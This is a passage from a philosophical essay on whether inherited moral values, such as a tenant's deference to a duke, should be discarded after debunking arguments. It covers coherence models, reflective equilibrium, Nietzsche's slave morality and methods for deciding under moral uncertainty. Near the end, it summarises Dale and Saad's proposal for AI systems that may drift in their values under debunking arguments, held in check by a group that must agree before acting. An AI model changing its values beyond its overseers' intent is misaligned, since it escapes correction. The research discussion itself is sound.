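But a combination can have nearly the best total and still contain the wrong values. In the tenant's original problem, the best total is 15, so a combination needs about 13.2 to reach 87.8 per cent of it. Dropping only deference gives 15, but keeping all four values gives 14, and so does keeping only equality. All three pass, so the guarantee does little to help the tenant decide whether to bow.

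In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright finds conceptual confusions in using the model to explain how people manage to reason well. The tenant can still use it to see what he would be trying to achieve if he wanted his values to fit together, even if nothing in his head resembles the calculation.

### When the tenant can stop early

The general problem is hard, but many particular questions within it are easy. Suppose promise-keeping has support of 6 on its own, and all its links to other values add up to 4. If the tenant rejected it, he would lose 6 points and gain at most 4, so he should keep it whatever he decides about dukes, families, God or anything else. He can judge a value without judging the others when its own support is stronger than all its links combined.

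Under the original weights, he can decide whether to accept deference in nearly the same way. Equality's own support is 5, and its only link is a conflict with deference worth 4, so equality belongs in every best combination. Once he has accepted equality, he gains 4 by rejecting deference and loses at most 3, which is deference's own support plus its link to loyalty. He doesn't need to know how much loyalty and partiality are worth, or how strongly they support each other.

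This shortcut fails after he reads the pamphlet, because equality's links then total 6 and its own support is only 5. He has to look at more of the network. If he tries all the combinations, he finds that he should reject deference however strong the conflict between partiality and equality is. The strength of that conflict affects only loyalty and partiality, and he should drop both if it is greater than 1. So he can be quite sure that he should reject deference to the duke while he is still unsure whether to favor his own children.

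Some verdicts hold under every weighting of values that a person finds plausible. Utilitarians, followers of Kant and most religious believers weigh values very differently, but nearly all of them now condemn slavery, and they didn't have to agree on the weights first. This kind of agreement is reassuring, but what people find plausible changes over time. Three hundred years ago, many educated people would have found weightings that permitted slavery plausible.

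The network can also help people find out what they disagree about. Under the original weights, the tenant should drop deference if equality's own support is above 3 and keep it if that support is below 3. A royalist and a radical who accept all the other numbers can therefore stop arguing about loyalty and family life and argue instead about how much support equality has on its own.

The royalist will probably say that the tenant has left out some links. Suppose the parson teaches that the duke is the father of his people, and that children who don't honour the duke will soon stop honouring their parents. If the tenant believes this, he has to add a support link between deference and family partiality. If that link has a weight of 2 and the original weights stay the same, dropping deference alone still scores 15, but keeping everything and keeping only equality now score 16 each. The tenant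 must therefore either keep deference or give up loyalty and family partiality along with it.

This looks very much like Lewis's all-or-nothing choice, but here the parson's teaching has created it. Anyone who wants to protect a weak value has a reason to tie it to strong ones. A tenant who feels that his whole morality would collapse if he stopped bowing should therefore examine the links between his values as well as the values themselves. He can ask whether people who don't bow to dukes neglect their parents, and a week in the free town might give him a good idea of the answer. If they don't, he can drop deference and keep his other values.

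### Simulated reflection

Reflective equilibrium also involves making values fit together, but the term refers to the process as well as the result. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who wanted to justify rules of inference. Rawls later brought it into ethics. For decades, philosophers described the process only loosely.

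Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of it and ran it on a computer. A simulated person starts with some commitments and looks for a theory that systematises them. She then adjusts her commitments to the theory, adjusts the theory to her new commitments, and continues in this way. She is trying to do well on three measures:

- *Account:* how well the theory accounts for her present commitments.
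- *Systematicity:* how much the theory covers with few principles.
- *Faithfulness:* how close her present commitments are to the ones she started with.

These can pull in different directions, so the model gives each a weight and adds them. Suppose the tenant begins with three commitments: he owes the duke a bow because of the duke's birth, nobody owes the miller's son a bow because of *his* birth, and a child's birth shouldn't affect her share of the bread in a famine. The theory that birth alone entitles nobody to anything is simple and fits two of the three. If he adopts it, he has to give up bowing, which makes him less faithful to his initial commitments. He could instead add an exception for dukes, which would fit all three commitments but make the theory less systematic. The right choice depends on the weights, and a royalist will probably want to give faithfulness a large one.

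DebateLab@KIT's project summary, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, reports that a simulated person in this model always reaches a fixed point, where further adjustment changes nothing. Beisbart and colleagues also found that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments. The model contains no moral facts, so the improvement must be in how well the commitments fit together. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later ran more numerical tests of such models in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

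Reaching a fixed point isn't the same as reaching the best state available. After the revolution, for example, the tenant was stuck with only equality. But the results do show that, at least in the model, people who have to adjust everything to everything else eventually stop. This answers one common complaint about holism, that they could go round in circles forever.

People who use reflective equilibrium don't all settle on the same views, however. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities whose members used the method. Every member was sure to reach an equilibrium, and the researchers placed many constraints on how members deliberated, but the communities still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is for people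 to agree with one another while each person's own views are coherent.

The village has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Two tenants might agree on every original weight except equality's own support, which one puts at 5 and the other at 2. If both reason perfectly, the first will stop bowing and the second will stop believing in equality. Both will then have values that fit together well, so neither can show that the other's fit together badly.

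What they know about the origins of their values could still make a difference. Suppose the historian convinces the tenant who bows that his reverence came entirely from the steward's threats, and he cuts deference's own support from 1 to 0. His present combination falls from 13 to 12, which ties it with dropping deference and keeping equality. But if the historian then discovers that the tenant learned about equality from a pamphlet by the duke's jealous cousin, he may cut equality's support too and go back to bowing.

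## Are inherited moral intuitions "slave morality", and would that be a reason to reject them?

The tenant who learned about equality from a pamphlet by the duke's jealous cousin got that value from a resentful source. Nietzsche thought the same was true of Europeans in general, who inherited compassion, humility and belief in equal worth from people who hated their masters and couldn't fight them. He called these values slave morality. If he was right, the values the tenant uses to judge deference have at least as unflattering a history as deference.

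### Two meanings of "good"

Nietzsche described two basic kinds of morality in *Beyond Good and Evil*, in passages that Archie and Archie reprint in *Slave and Master Morality*. Master morality begins with a ruling class that is pleased with itself. Its members call themselves good, meaning noble, proud and truthful, and call everyone else bad, meaning contemptible. A noble doesn't ask whether anyone agrees, and assumes that whatever harms him is harmful in itself. He may help an unfortunate person, but mostly because he has power to spare rather than out of pity. He has duties only to his equals.

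Slave morality begins with people who suffer under such a class and distrust whatever it honours. They admire qualities that make a hard life bearable, such as sympathy, patience and humility. They contrast good with *evil*, and the evil person is powerful and frightening, much like the person the nobles called good. Nietzsche describes the good person in this morality as harmless and perhaps a little stupid. He thought that most later civilisations mixed the two moralities, and that one person could hold both.

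The first essay of Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* describes how slave morality became dominant. As Prescott-Couch (2023) summarises it in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, a caste of priests reversed the masters' judgements out of *ressentiment*, the stored resentment of people who can't act against those who dominate them. The new morality spread because many other people shared the feeling. It let the weak look down on the strong and treat their own weakness as a choice.

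Nietzsche compared people with a slave morality to lambs who resent the eagles that carry them off. The lambs decide that eagles are evil, and that whatever is least like an eagle must be good. In our village, the duke's grandfather boasted of his courage and called his tenants cowards. Then the parson told the tenants that God loves the meek. A tenant who had been too afraid to stop the steward from hitting him could now say that he had forgiven the steward.

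Nietzsche's story is very thin as history. Bernard Williams, whom Prescott-Couch quotes, complained that it has "some vaguely situated masters and slaves" and a change that had something to do with Jews or Christians. Nietzsche may still have understood how resentment works. But his story is much weaker evidence of where one person's compassion came from than the eviction records are of where the tenant's reverence came from.

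### Which order does it protect?

Nietzsche's argument is a poor fit for anyone who wants to discard values that only protect the existing order. On his account, the values he attacks began by overturning an order that he admired. He thought that every improvement in humanity had been the work of an aristocratic society with many ranks and some form of slavery.

Nietzsche associated deference to rank mostly with master morality. He considered reverence for age, tradition and ancestors typical of the powerful, and he took faith in progress as a sign of low origins. But he also thought that ordinary people in dependent classes had always accepted whatever worth their masters assigned them. A tenant who thinks little of himself because the duke does is following that habit, which Nietzsche considered slavish but much older than the priests' revolt. If the tenant then stops bowing because he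 believes all souls are equal before God, Nietzsche would say that he is still servile, but in a different way.

Compassion and equality eventually became official values, which judges and politicians now cite to justify what they do. So whether a value protects the existing order depends partly on the period. Under a rule of discarding whatever protects the existing order, people would have kept compassion in ancient Rome but might have to discard it today, even if compassion itself had not changed.

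Slave morality also probably overturned less than Nietzsche supposed. In *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, Smyth (2020) doubts that the Christian doctrine of equal souls was a major cause of modern demands for liberation, because it coexisted with some of the worst institutionalised oppression for well over a thousand years.

### Whom does humility serve?

Marx attacked humility too, but for the opposite reason. In an 1847 newspaper article, he complained that Christianity preached submissiveness and humility to workers who needed courage and pride. A humble worker doesn't ask for much, so on this view humility serves the masters. Nietzsche thought it served the slaves, because it comforted them and put their masters in the wrong.

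Both stories are easy to tell, so we should want evidence before believing either. In a comment included in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, Metaphysiocrat suggests that humility has more than one source. Dominant people demand it and punish those who don't show it. Groups of equals also encourage it, because they worry that anyone who stands out may be trying to become their master. Metaphysiocrat cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that foragers gently rebuke powerful individuals and kill them if they don't back down.

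A historian could test these explanations in the village. If humility mainly serves the duke, the historian should find his steward enforcing it and nobody expecting it of the duke. If it mainly serves the tenants, neighbours should do most of the enforcing, and pride should offend them most in the powerful. The historian might find both patterns, since neighbours can laugh at a boastful miller in the same village where the steward fines a tenant for keeping his hat on. Marxists who say that humility exists *because* it serves the masters also need to supply the mechanism that Elster asked for, as do Nietzscheans who say that it exists because it comforts the slaves.

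Marx and Nietzsche could both be right. If tenants invented a morality to console themselves, it might also benefit their landlord by making them content enough never to ask for lower rents.

We can't determine what humility is worth just from whom it helps most. Even if it helps the duke most, the tenant might still benefit from remembering that he could be wrong, which is why Metaphysiocrat thinks a little humility is healthy. Humility might also be bad for the tenants in the long run, even if it turned out to help them most.

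### Does compassion only serve the weak?

People who worry about slave morality may be worried about quite different things:

- Inherited compassion and equality may only serve the weak.
- People who reject these inherited values may themselves be acting from resentment or a wish for power.
- A rule against self-serving values may discard protections for vulnerable people along with deference to dukes.

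The complaint that compassion serves the weak is incomplete, because we normally want someone to help them. People also move in and out of this group, since even the strongest person was once a baby and may live to be old. A critic of compassion therefore needs to show that it has some serious drawback.

The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks Nietzsche's main objection to morality was such a cost. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004), Nietzsche believed morality harms the highest kind of human being. Nietzsche's favourite examples were Goethe, Beethoven and himself.

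Nietzsche thought people differ so much in body and mind that one morality can't be good for everybody. His example was Cornaro, an Italian writer who ate very little, lived a long time and recommended his diet to everyone. Nietzsche thought Cornaro had confused cause and effect. Cornaro's metabolism was so slow that he fell ill whenever he ate more, so the diet suited him but would be bad for most people. In the same way, a morality that suits most people may be bad for someone like Beethoven.

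Nietzsche believed that great achievements require great suffering. He claimed to have thought with unusual clarity during a three-day migraine. If he was right, a morality that treats comfort as good and suffering as bad will discourage the suffering that exceptional people need.

Leiter raises an objection to Nietzsche that he calls the Harm Puzzle. Moral rules require us to relieve suffering because people are usually better off without it. If young Beethoven was better off suffering, why couldn't the rules include an exception for him? Leiter answers that Nietzsche was concerned with how morality affects people in a culture, whatever its rules strictly imply. A gifted boy who grows up among people who want comfort above all will probably want it too. He may then spend his life seeking pleasure and feeling sorry for himself instead of composing.

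Leiter finds this plausible, but recognises that it is an empirical claim. Nietzsche gave no figures to support it. A list of artists who suffered is poor evidence, because we would also need to count the gifted people whom suffering stopped. Suppose hunger ruins half of the potential great composers in a harsh society, and comfort distracts a third of them in a kind one. The kind society would then produce more great composers.

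Even if compassion prevents some symphonies from being written, someone has to decide how much ordinary comfort a symphony is worth. Leiter reads Nietzsche as denying objective facts about value, including any that would favour his own love of greatness. On this reading, Nietzsche wanted to free exceptional readers from a morality that was bad for them, and had no plan to reform society. He gives a tenant who wants a warm house and healthy children no reason to want something else.

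### What is the history supposed to prove?

If Nietzsche's complaint was that morality harms exceptional people, it isn't obvious why he needed a story about priests. Many readers assume the story is a debunking argument, and Prescott-Couch examines two versions of this reading.

In one version of the argument, Nietzsche explains our moral beliefs without mentioning moral facts, and if moral facts explain nothing that we observe, we have no reason to believe in them. In the other version, our moral beliefs are unjustified because we got them from vengeful priests, who are an unreliable source. The two versions are hard to combine because the second, like the debunking arguments Kahane discussed, assumes that there are moral truths the priests could get wrong.

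Both versions also count against master morality. The nobles called themselves good because it pleased them, which is hardly more reliable than the priests' method. Nietzsche preferred master morality anyway, so his main objection to slave morality can't have been that its method was unreliable. He also didn't need the story about the priests just to explain morality without moral facts. His opponent Paul Rée had already done that by arguing that people came to praise unselfishness because it was useful to society.

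Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche was actually attacking the practice of debunking values by their origins. He wrote that a morality might have grown out of an error, and that discovering this would not even touch the question of its value. He also believed that everything people now call good has cruelty and horror somewhere in its past. Slavery, for instance, helped to make Greek philosophy possible. Queloz and Cueni reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

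1. We tend to assume that genuine values can't have shameful origins.
2. Honest history will find shameful origins for all our values.
3. So we must either call all our values into question or give up the assumption.
4. Calling them all into question leads to nihilism, the view that nothing has value, which we should avoid at all costs.
5. So we should give up the assumption.

They call this assumption the ascetic conception of values and regard it as a leftover from religion. Someone who stops believing in God and concludes that nothing matters still thinks value needs a pure source.

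The step about nihilism is the weakest, because an unwelcome conclusion can be true. But the assumption looks doubtful even without that step. Nobody thinks chemistry is false because alchemists helped to start it, and it is hard to see why values should need better origins. If Queloz and Cueni are right, the tenant can learn that resentful people invented equality and still believe in it, as long as it helps people live well and he can face the truth about its history.

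Prescott-Couch also finds it puzzling that Nietzsche spends so long on morality's distant past. Nietzsche judges moralities by what they are like now and what they will do in future, and he insists that morality has changed enormously. Its distant past should then be a poor guide to what he is judging. Similarly, an employer who cares only about applicants' present skills would have little reason to investigate who was incompetent years ago.

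Prescott-Couch suggests several reasons history might still matter. Nietzsche's opponents may care about it even if he doesn't. For example, if the Ten Commandments have authority because God gave them to Moses, it matters whether God did. Studying the past may also help us see how morality still works, because we have less at stake in it, just as we often see the problems in other people's relationships more clearly than those in our own. History may also show that our values came from several sources and don't fit together.

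If the tenant got his idea of honour from the duke's ancestors and his idea of equality from their victims, that would help explain why he can't find a combination that keeps everything he believes. But mixed origins are only weak evidence that values conflict. English took its vocabulary from both Germanic settlers and French-speaking conquerors, and the two sets of words work together in one language. The tenant still has to compare honour with equality and see where they conflict.

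### The argument among the bloggers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that "slave morality" is just an insulting name for ordinary morality, and that people who complain about it want an excuse for not caring about others. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman* that someone could object to slave morality without favouring cruelty.

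Alexander thinks slave morality encourages people to make themselves small. He cites the blogger Ozy Brennan, who points out that some people have goals a corpse would meet better than any living person, such as making nobody angry, needing fewer things and never breaking a rule. Brennan recommends goals a corpse could not meet, such as writing a novel or learning linear algebra.

He also suggests that people use slave morality to avoid being judged on what they have achieved. We can judge people by the good they do minus the harm, but slave moralists look almost entirely at the harm. By that standard, a surgeon who saves 500 patients and kills two by mistake is worse than someone who does nothing. Master moralists make the opposite mistake and ignore the harm.

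But Alexander doesn't want master morality either. His example is the influencer and former kickboxer Andrew Tate, who in Alexander's telling answers serious accusations by saying that he is strong and successful and owns a Bugatti. Alexander wants to feel contempt for him. Yet if he subtracts vices from virtues, enough skill at kickboxing could outweigh cruelty. If he says instead that no amount of skill could, he seems to be looking only at harm again. He settles for a liberal compromise in which everyone is equal before the law, and talented people may keep their wealth and power if they also benefit others and don't claim to be superior.

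Alexander published replies from both sides. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that living like a corpse is bad, but said he had been defending concern for other people, which is compatible with great ambition. Walt Bismarck, a right-wing blogger, said that he had different values and that his critics had no right to treat theirs as universal. Alexander apologised for summarising this position as liking cruelty, but added that a person can follow his own moral system consistently and still be bad.

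A Nietzsche scholar who posts as Hilarius Bookbinder objected that Nietzsche never wanted the old master morality back. Nietzsche found the ancient nobles crude and hoped that people would create new values. Alexander wondered how people were supposed to choose these values. Someone could make painting everything in the world green his highest value, and it is hard to say what is wrong with this without appealing to some other value.

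The most useful reply came from Metaphysiocrat, who thinks people use "slave morality" for three things: joining together against domination, humility, and benevolence towards everyone. They also use "master morality" for both dominating others and being excellent at something. A person can admire excellence, resist domination and care about strangers without contradiction. In the village, the tenant who refuses to bow thinks it is bad to be a slave, while his humble neighbour may think it is good. If we call both attitudes slave morality, we miss what they disagree about.

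### Who is resentful now?

Several people in this exchange turned Nietzsche's suspicion on his admirers or on Nietzsche himself. Metaphysiocrat thinks some admirers loudly reject slave morality so they can imagine being pirates or warlords, when they actually work in offices and feel dominated by others. The writer Sam Kriss argues that master morality was invented by a weak man, since Nietzsche was ill for most of his life and unlucky in love. Kriss means this partly as praise, because he thinks Nietzsche refused to take comfort in resentment.

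As with Marx's skin disease, this suspicion can't settle whether the critic is right. For the reason Kahane gave, it has more force against someone who has no argument and says only that compassion strikes him as contemptible. If he began to feel this just after someone humiliated him, he should trust the feeling less.

The inherited values a critic keeps can also indicate his motives. Suppose he gives up compassion and fairness but still expects his employer to honour their contract. He has dropped the values that restrain him and kept one that restrains somebody else, which suggests that he wants power more than truth. Similarly, if the village radical would stop objecting to hereditary rank as soon as the duke offered him a title, he probably objected to his own rank more than to the system.

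### Protections for the vulnerable

Suppose the villagers respond to this suspicion by adopting a rule against holding any value that serves one's own interests. The duke would have to give up his belief in rank, and a sick tenant would have to give up his belief that nobody should evict the sick. The rule would hurt the tenant more, because the duke would still have his land and his steward even if he believed in nothing, while the tenant may have little to protect him except other people's agreement that evicting him would be wrong.

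A rule against values that protect the existing order would have a similar result. Once the village has banned evicting sick tenants, respect for the ban helps keep the village as it is.

The villagers could make an exception for values that protect people from domination. Smyth calls these emancipatory values. He contrasts them with natural order values, according to which people at the bottom of a hierarchy belong there by nature, as Aristotle thought some slaves did. But a royalist will ask why emancipatory values deserve an exception, and we can't just answer that they are correct.

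Smyth points out that a slave-owner could also assume that his values are true and describe the history that led to them as progress. A good history of our values should therefore show signs of improvement that someone with different moral commitments could recognise. He compares this to medicine, where a person who doesn't accept modern theories of disease can still see that people live longer.

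His own history, which he admits is sketchy, begins in about the sixteenth century. He describes three conditions that made emancipatory values possible:

- *Inwardness:* People began to pay more attention to their own thoughts and feelings. A military gentleman wrote to Rousseau that he had wept "delicious tears" over the heroine of *Julie*. Smyth doubts that such novels made readers kinder, since this man probably treated women no better afterwards. He thinks readers learned to treasure their own inner lives, which made suffering seem a more fundamental evil.
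- *Resources:* People became harder to crush. About 300,000 German peasants joined the revolt of 1524–25, and the authorities killed about 100,000 of them. Most participants in the German and Austrian revolutions of 1848 suffered nothing worse than exile.
- *Mobility:* People could join others far away. Working-class women in northern Britain who heard about feminism in London could take a train there.

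He says that authoritarian terror then acted as a trigger, and concludes that the history as a whole vindicates emancipatory values.

It partly passes his own test. A royalist can agree that people usually think better when they can read, have enough to eat and are free to travel than when they are frightened and isolated. If belief in equality spreads under the first conditions and deference depends on the second, that is some evidence for equality. But resources also help people win, whether or not they are right. The peasants of 1524 may have wanted much the same things as the rebels of 1848 and simply lost. Hanson's objection to Huemer applies here, since wealth can change people's values without improving them. A follower of Nietzsche would also say that comfort was bound to make the herd approve of the feelings it already had.

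Smyth claims only that emancipatory values are better supported than the values they replaced. He doesn't think any history could show that a value is justified in an absolute sense.

He also suspects that these values always refer to some particular group in danger of domination, so people who share the values can still disagree about policy. One person wants to keep migrants out because he thinks they take jobs from the poorest citizens, and another wants to let them in because the migrants are poor themselves. Both appeal to concern for the worst-off. The royalist can too, by claiming that bandits would rob the weakest tenants first if there were no duke.

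The villagers can at least check this claim, for example by finding out how the poor and the sick are doing in the free town. Asking who benefits from believing it won't tell them whether it's true. The duke benefits if people think he keeps the bandits away, but he may in fact be keeping them away. The sick tenant benefits from the ban on evictions, and that is most of the reason for having it.

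## What should one do before the sorting is finished?

The villagers might need years to find out whether the poor do better in the free town. Meanwhile, the steward rides past every morning, and the tenant has to decide whether to take off his hat. He suspects that deference only protects the duke, but he hasn't proved it.

### Five ways to treat a suspect value

The simplest option is to discard the suspect value. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, could not see why intuitions left over from our evolutionary history should have any normative force. Cosker-Rowland, in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls a debunking argument local when it targets only some moral beliefs, and cites Singer's and Greene's attacks on deontological views. A tenant who discarded deference in this way would stop taking off his hat to his landlord. But a value with a bad history can still be right,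 and he would be giving this one up on suspicion.

He could give deference less weight instead. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, argue that a debunking argument should lower our confidence in a moral view, but never to zero. Someone with zero confidence is certain that no future evidence could support the view, and no debunking argument could justify that. We also can't be sure that the argument is sound. So a tenant who was 70 per cent confident that dukes deserve reverence might drop to 30 per cent and still give deference some weight in his decisions.

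He could also keep following the rule without believing in it. The philosopher Richard Joyce recommends something similar for morality as a whole. Joyce is a moral error theorist, who thinks all moral judgements are false. *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* compares what error theorists could do next. They could get rid of their moral judgements, keep them, or replace them with desire-like attitudes, beliefs about non-moral facts, or fictional attitudes. Joyce favours fictional attitudes, so he would have us treat morality a little like a story we are absorbed in.

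A tenant who bowed in this spirit would avoid trouble with the steward and could easily change his mind later. But his children couldn't see that he was pretending, so they would probably grow up to bow sincerely. Critics also doubt that people will resist a strong temptation for the sake of a rule they think is fictional, which might not matter for bowing but would matter a great deal for promises.

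One could also defer only in some settings. Greene's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems suggests one way to choose them, though Greene (2017) reports that Railton is more optimistic about intuition in general. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used a different test in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), objecting mainly to people using an advantage in one area of life to gain advantages in others. On his approach, the tenant might bow at the harvest supper but refuse to let rank count when a court decides who owns a field.

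Finally, the village could try living without deference in a way it can undo. For one summer, it could stop fining people who keep their hats on. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wanted people to be free to try "experiments of living" so that everyone could see which turned out well. Karl Popper wanted reformers to make small changes so that they could tell what each change did and correct their mistakes.

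Giving up promise-keeping for a while would be a bad way to test it, because people who broke their promises all summer would find that nobody trusted them in the autumn. Testing parental love this way would be worse, because a child whose parents treated him like a stranger for a year couldn't get that year back.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose the villagers think there is a 0.7 chance that deference only protects the duke. They would gain 10 by dropping it if that is true, but lose 40 if it isn't, perhaps because deference helps to keep the peace.

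- *Expected gain from dropping it:* 0.7 × 10 = 7
- *Expected loss from dropping it:* 0.3 × 40 = 12

They should therefore keep deference for now, even though they think it is probably worthless. With these stakes, dropping it would make sense only if they were more than 80 per cent sure it was worthless.

The answer changes if the villagers can drop the custom on trial and bring it back at the first sign of trouble, because they might then lose only 10. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, against an expected gain of 7, so they should try it.

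A short trial would probably also bring a smaller gain. If it brought 8 instead of 10, the trial would still be worth 5.6 − 3 = 2.6, compared with 0 for keeping deference and −5 for dropping it for good. Yet the villagers can be certain that another option would turn out better, since they would do better to drop deference for good if it is worthless and to leave it alone if it is valuable.

The same apparent paradox arises in a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows one of the other drugs would do better.

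A trial doesn't always reduce the loss, though. A summer is too short to reveal slow harms like those from badly prepared cassava. The duke might also say that people defer only because they have never seen anyone stop. If he is right, the villagers couldn't restore the custom after the trial, and they could still lose 40.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The more serious weakness is that the villagers need values to choose the 10 and the 40. The royalist thinks dukes deserve honour even if nobody disturbs the peace, so he might put the loss at 400. The radical thinks every bow is a humiliation, so he might put the gain at 100. Even if they agreed on the probability and did the same arithmetic, the royalist would keep deference and the radical would drop it.

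Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty try to deal with this by assigning probabilities to the rival moral views as well. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman object that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever that person believes about them. But the tenant can't use this to decide what to do, because he doesn't know which principles are true.

If he simply followed the view he found most likely, he would ignore the royalist's view completely once he was 51 per cent confident in the radical's. He would do so even when the radical thought a choice hardly mattered and the royalist thought it would be a catastrophe.

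A more popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The tenant scores each option by how strongly each view recommends it, multiplies each score by his confidence in that view, and adds up the results for each option. Mogensen and MacAskill illustrate this with a villain who will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one yourself. Electrocuting the one person scores 25 on a utilitarian view and refusing scores 5, while a rights-based view reverses the scores. If you are 70 per cent confident in the rights-based view, refusing wins by 19 to 11, but if a debunking argument reduces your confidence to 30 per cent, electrocuting wins by the same margin.

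They use the example to answer Kahane, who had pointed out that evolution also explains why we believe pain is bad. Suppose a second debunking argument leaves you only 30 per cent confident that pain is bad. If pain doesn't matter, both options score 15 on either view. Electrocuting still wins, by 16.2 to 13.8, because a view on which the choice makes no difference can't change which option scores higher.

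The result is fragile, as Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge. On the rights-based view, electrocuting someone without consent might be wrong even if it doesn't hurt, so that electrocuting scores 10 and refusing scores 20 in that case. If you are then 90 per cent confident that pain doesn't matter, refusing scores higher, at 15.95 to 14.05. So the tenant can't infer what to do just from learning that a debunking argument has weakened one of his values. He also needs to know what his other values imply about the choice.

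### Comparing stakes across views

All of this assumes that the views share a scale, but it isn't obvious how to compare the royalist's 400 with the radical's 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several attempts to solve this problem, including looking for common ground. If the royalist and the radical think a hungry winter is equally bad, each can say how many hungry winters he would accept to get his way about bowing. This works only when the views overlap enough, and it is hard to see what a utilitarian and a follower of Kant could use as a shared measure.

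Another attempt gives every view equal influence by rescaling each one so that its best and worst available options are the same distance apart. But then a difference that is minor on one view, such as which hat someone wears, can count as much as a difference that is extremely serious on another.

Without some limit, anybody can win the argument by claiming that the stakes are enormous. Suppose the parson says that leaving one's hat on is a wrong of size 1,000,000. Even if he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the expected loss is 1,000, which far outweighs everything else in the village's calculation. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

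### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) offered a different model, which he described as a metaphor and didn't think was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it into a procedure:

1. Imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes and propose compromises.
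3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The delegates' false belief about the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always forbidden. If she followed the view she finds most likely, she would have the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible. But in an imagined parliament of 100 delegates, divided among the views in proportion to her confidence in each, 60 strongly oppose the pie, 10 the clams, and none the lentil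 curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry.

The tenant could use the same method. Suppose he is 70 per cent confident in the radical's view and 30 per cent in the royalist's, and the two views score his options like this (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Radical's view | Royalist's view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop bowing | 10 | 0 | **7.0** |
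| Bow only at the harvest supper | 8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Keep bowing | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he stops bowing. In the parliament, the radical delegates expect 7 from a lottery in which each delegate votes for their favourite option, because they have a 70 per cent chance of getting 10. The royalist delegates expect 3. Both groups do better by agreeing that he should bow only at the supper, which gives the radicals 8 and the royalists 4.

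If the royalist multiplies all his scores by 100, the tenant should keep bowing under the first method, because that option now scores 300. But the delegates would still make the same deal, because each group compares the options only on its own scale. The parliament therefore avoids comparing stakes and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

Voting could also leave the tenant switching repeatedly among options. With three equally credible views, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer bowing to nodding, two-thirds nodding to keeping the hat on, and two-thirds keeping the hat on to bowing. Newberry and Ord say the delegates could avoid this by deciding in one session everything he will ever do, but he could never work out what they would decide.

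The tenant also has to decide how many delegates each view gets. If he finds the royalist's view credible because of the steward's threats, some of its delegates are there because of those threats. A debunking argument gives him a reason to remove some of them, but no way to work out how many.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also make a parliamentary proposal, but their concern is giving AI systems appropriate values. They argue that a capable system may change its values when it encounters debunking arguments. They think changing too little is usually safer than changing too much, because people can correct too little change later, while too much could be catastrophic. They therefore suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with diverse outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. If an argument misled one member, it would probably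 fail to persuade the rest, and the group would do nothing. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this assumes acting is riskier than waiting, which isn't true in combat or on a motorway.

### Who pays for waiting?

It may not be true in the village either. If the villagers need near-unanimity to change anything, the duke needs only a few friends to keep everything as it is. He also continues to receive deference for as long as the villagers are thinking about it. The most serious objection to caution is that delay favours the people whom the present arrangement favours.

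We can put a rough limit on how long the villagers should wait. The original trial, with a gain of 10, was worth 7 − 3 = 4. Suppose a historian could eventually tell them for certain whether deference is worthless. They would then drop it only if it was, so her answer would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, or 3 more than the trial. If the tenants lose 1 for each year of waiting, they should wait up to three years for her answer. The duke loses nothing by waiting, so he will probably want her to continue her research after that.

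The British Parliament's debate over the slave trade shows how much harm a delay can do. In April 1792, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the trade. Henry Dundas, the Home Secretary, proposed ending it gradually, and the Commons agreed by 230 votes to 85. Members later chose 1796 as the final year, but the House of Lords put off a decision, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. In the meantime, merchants kept profiting from the trade, and British ships carried more than half a million Africans, who had no vote in the matter, into slavery. Historians disagree about how much of the delay was Dundas's fault, since the Lords might have blocked immediate abolition anyway.

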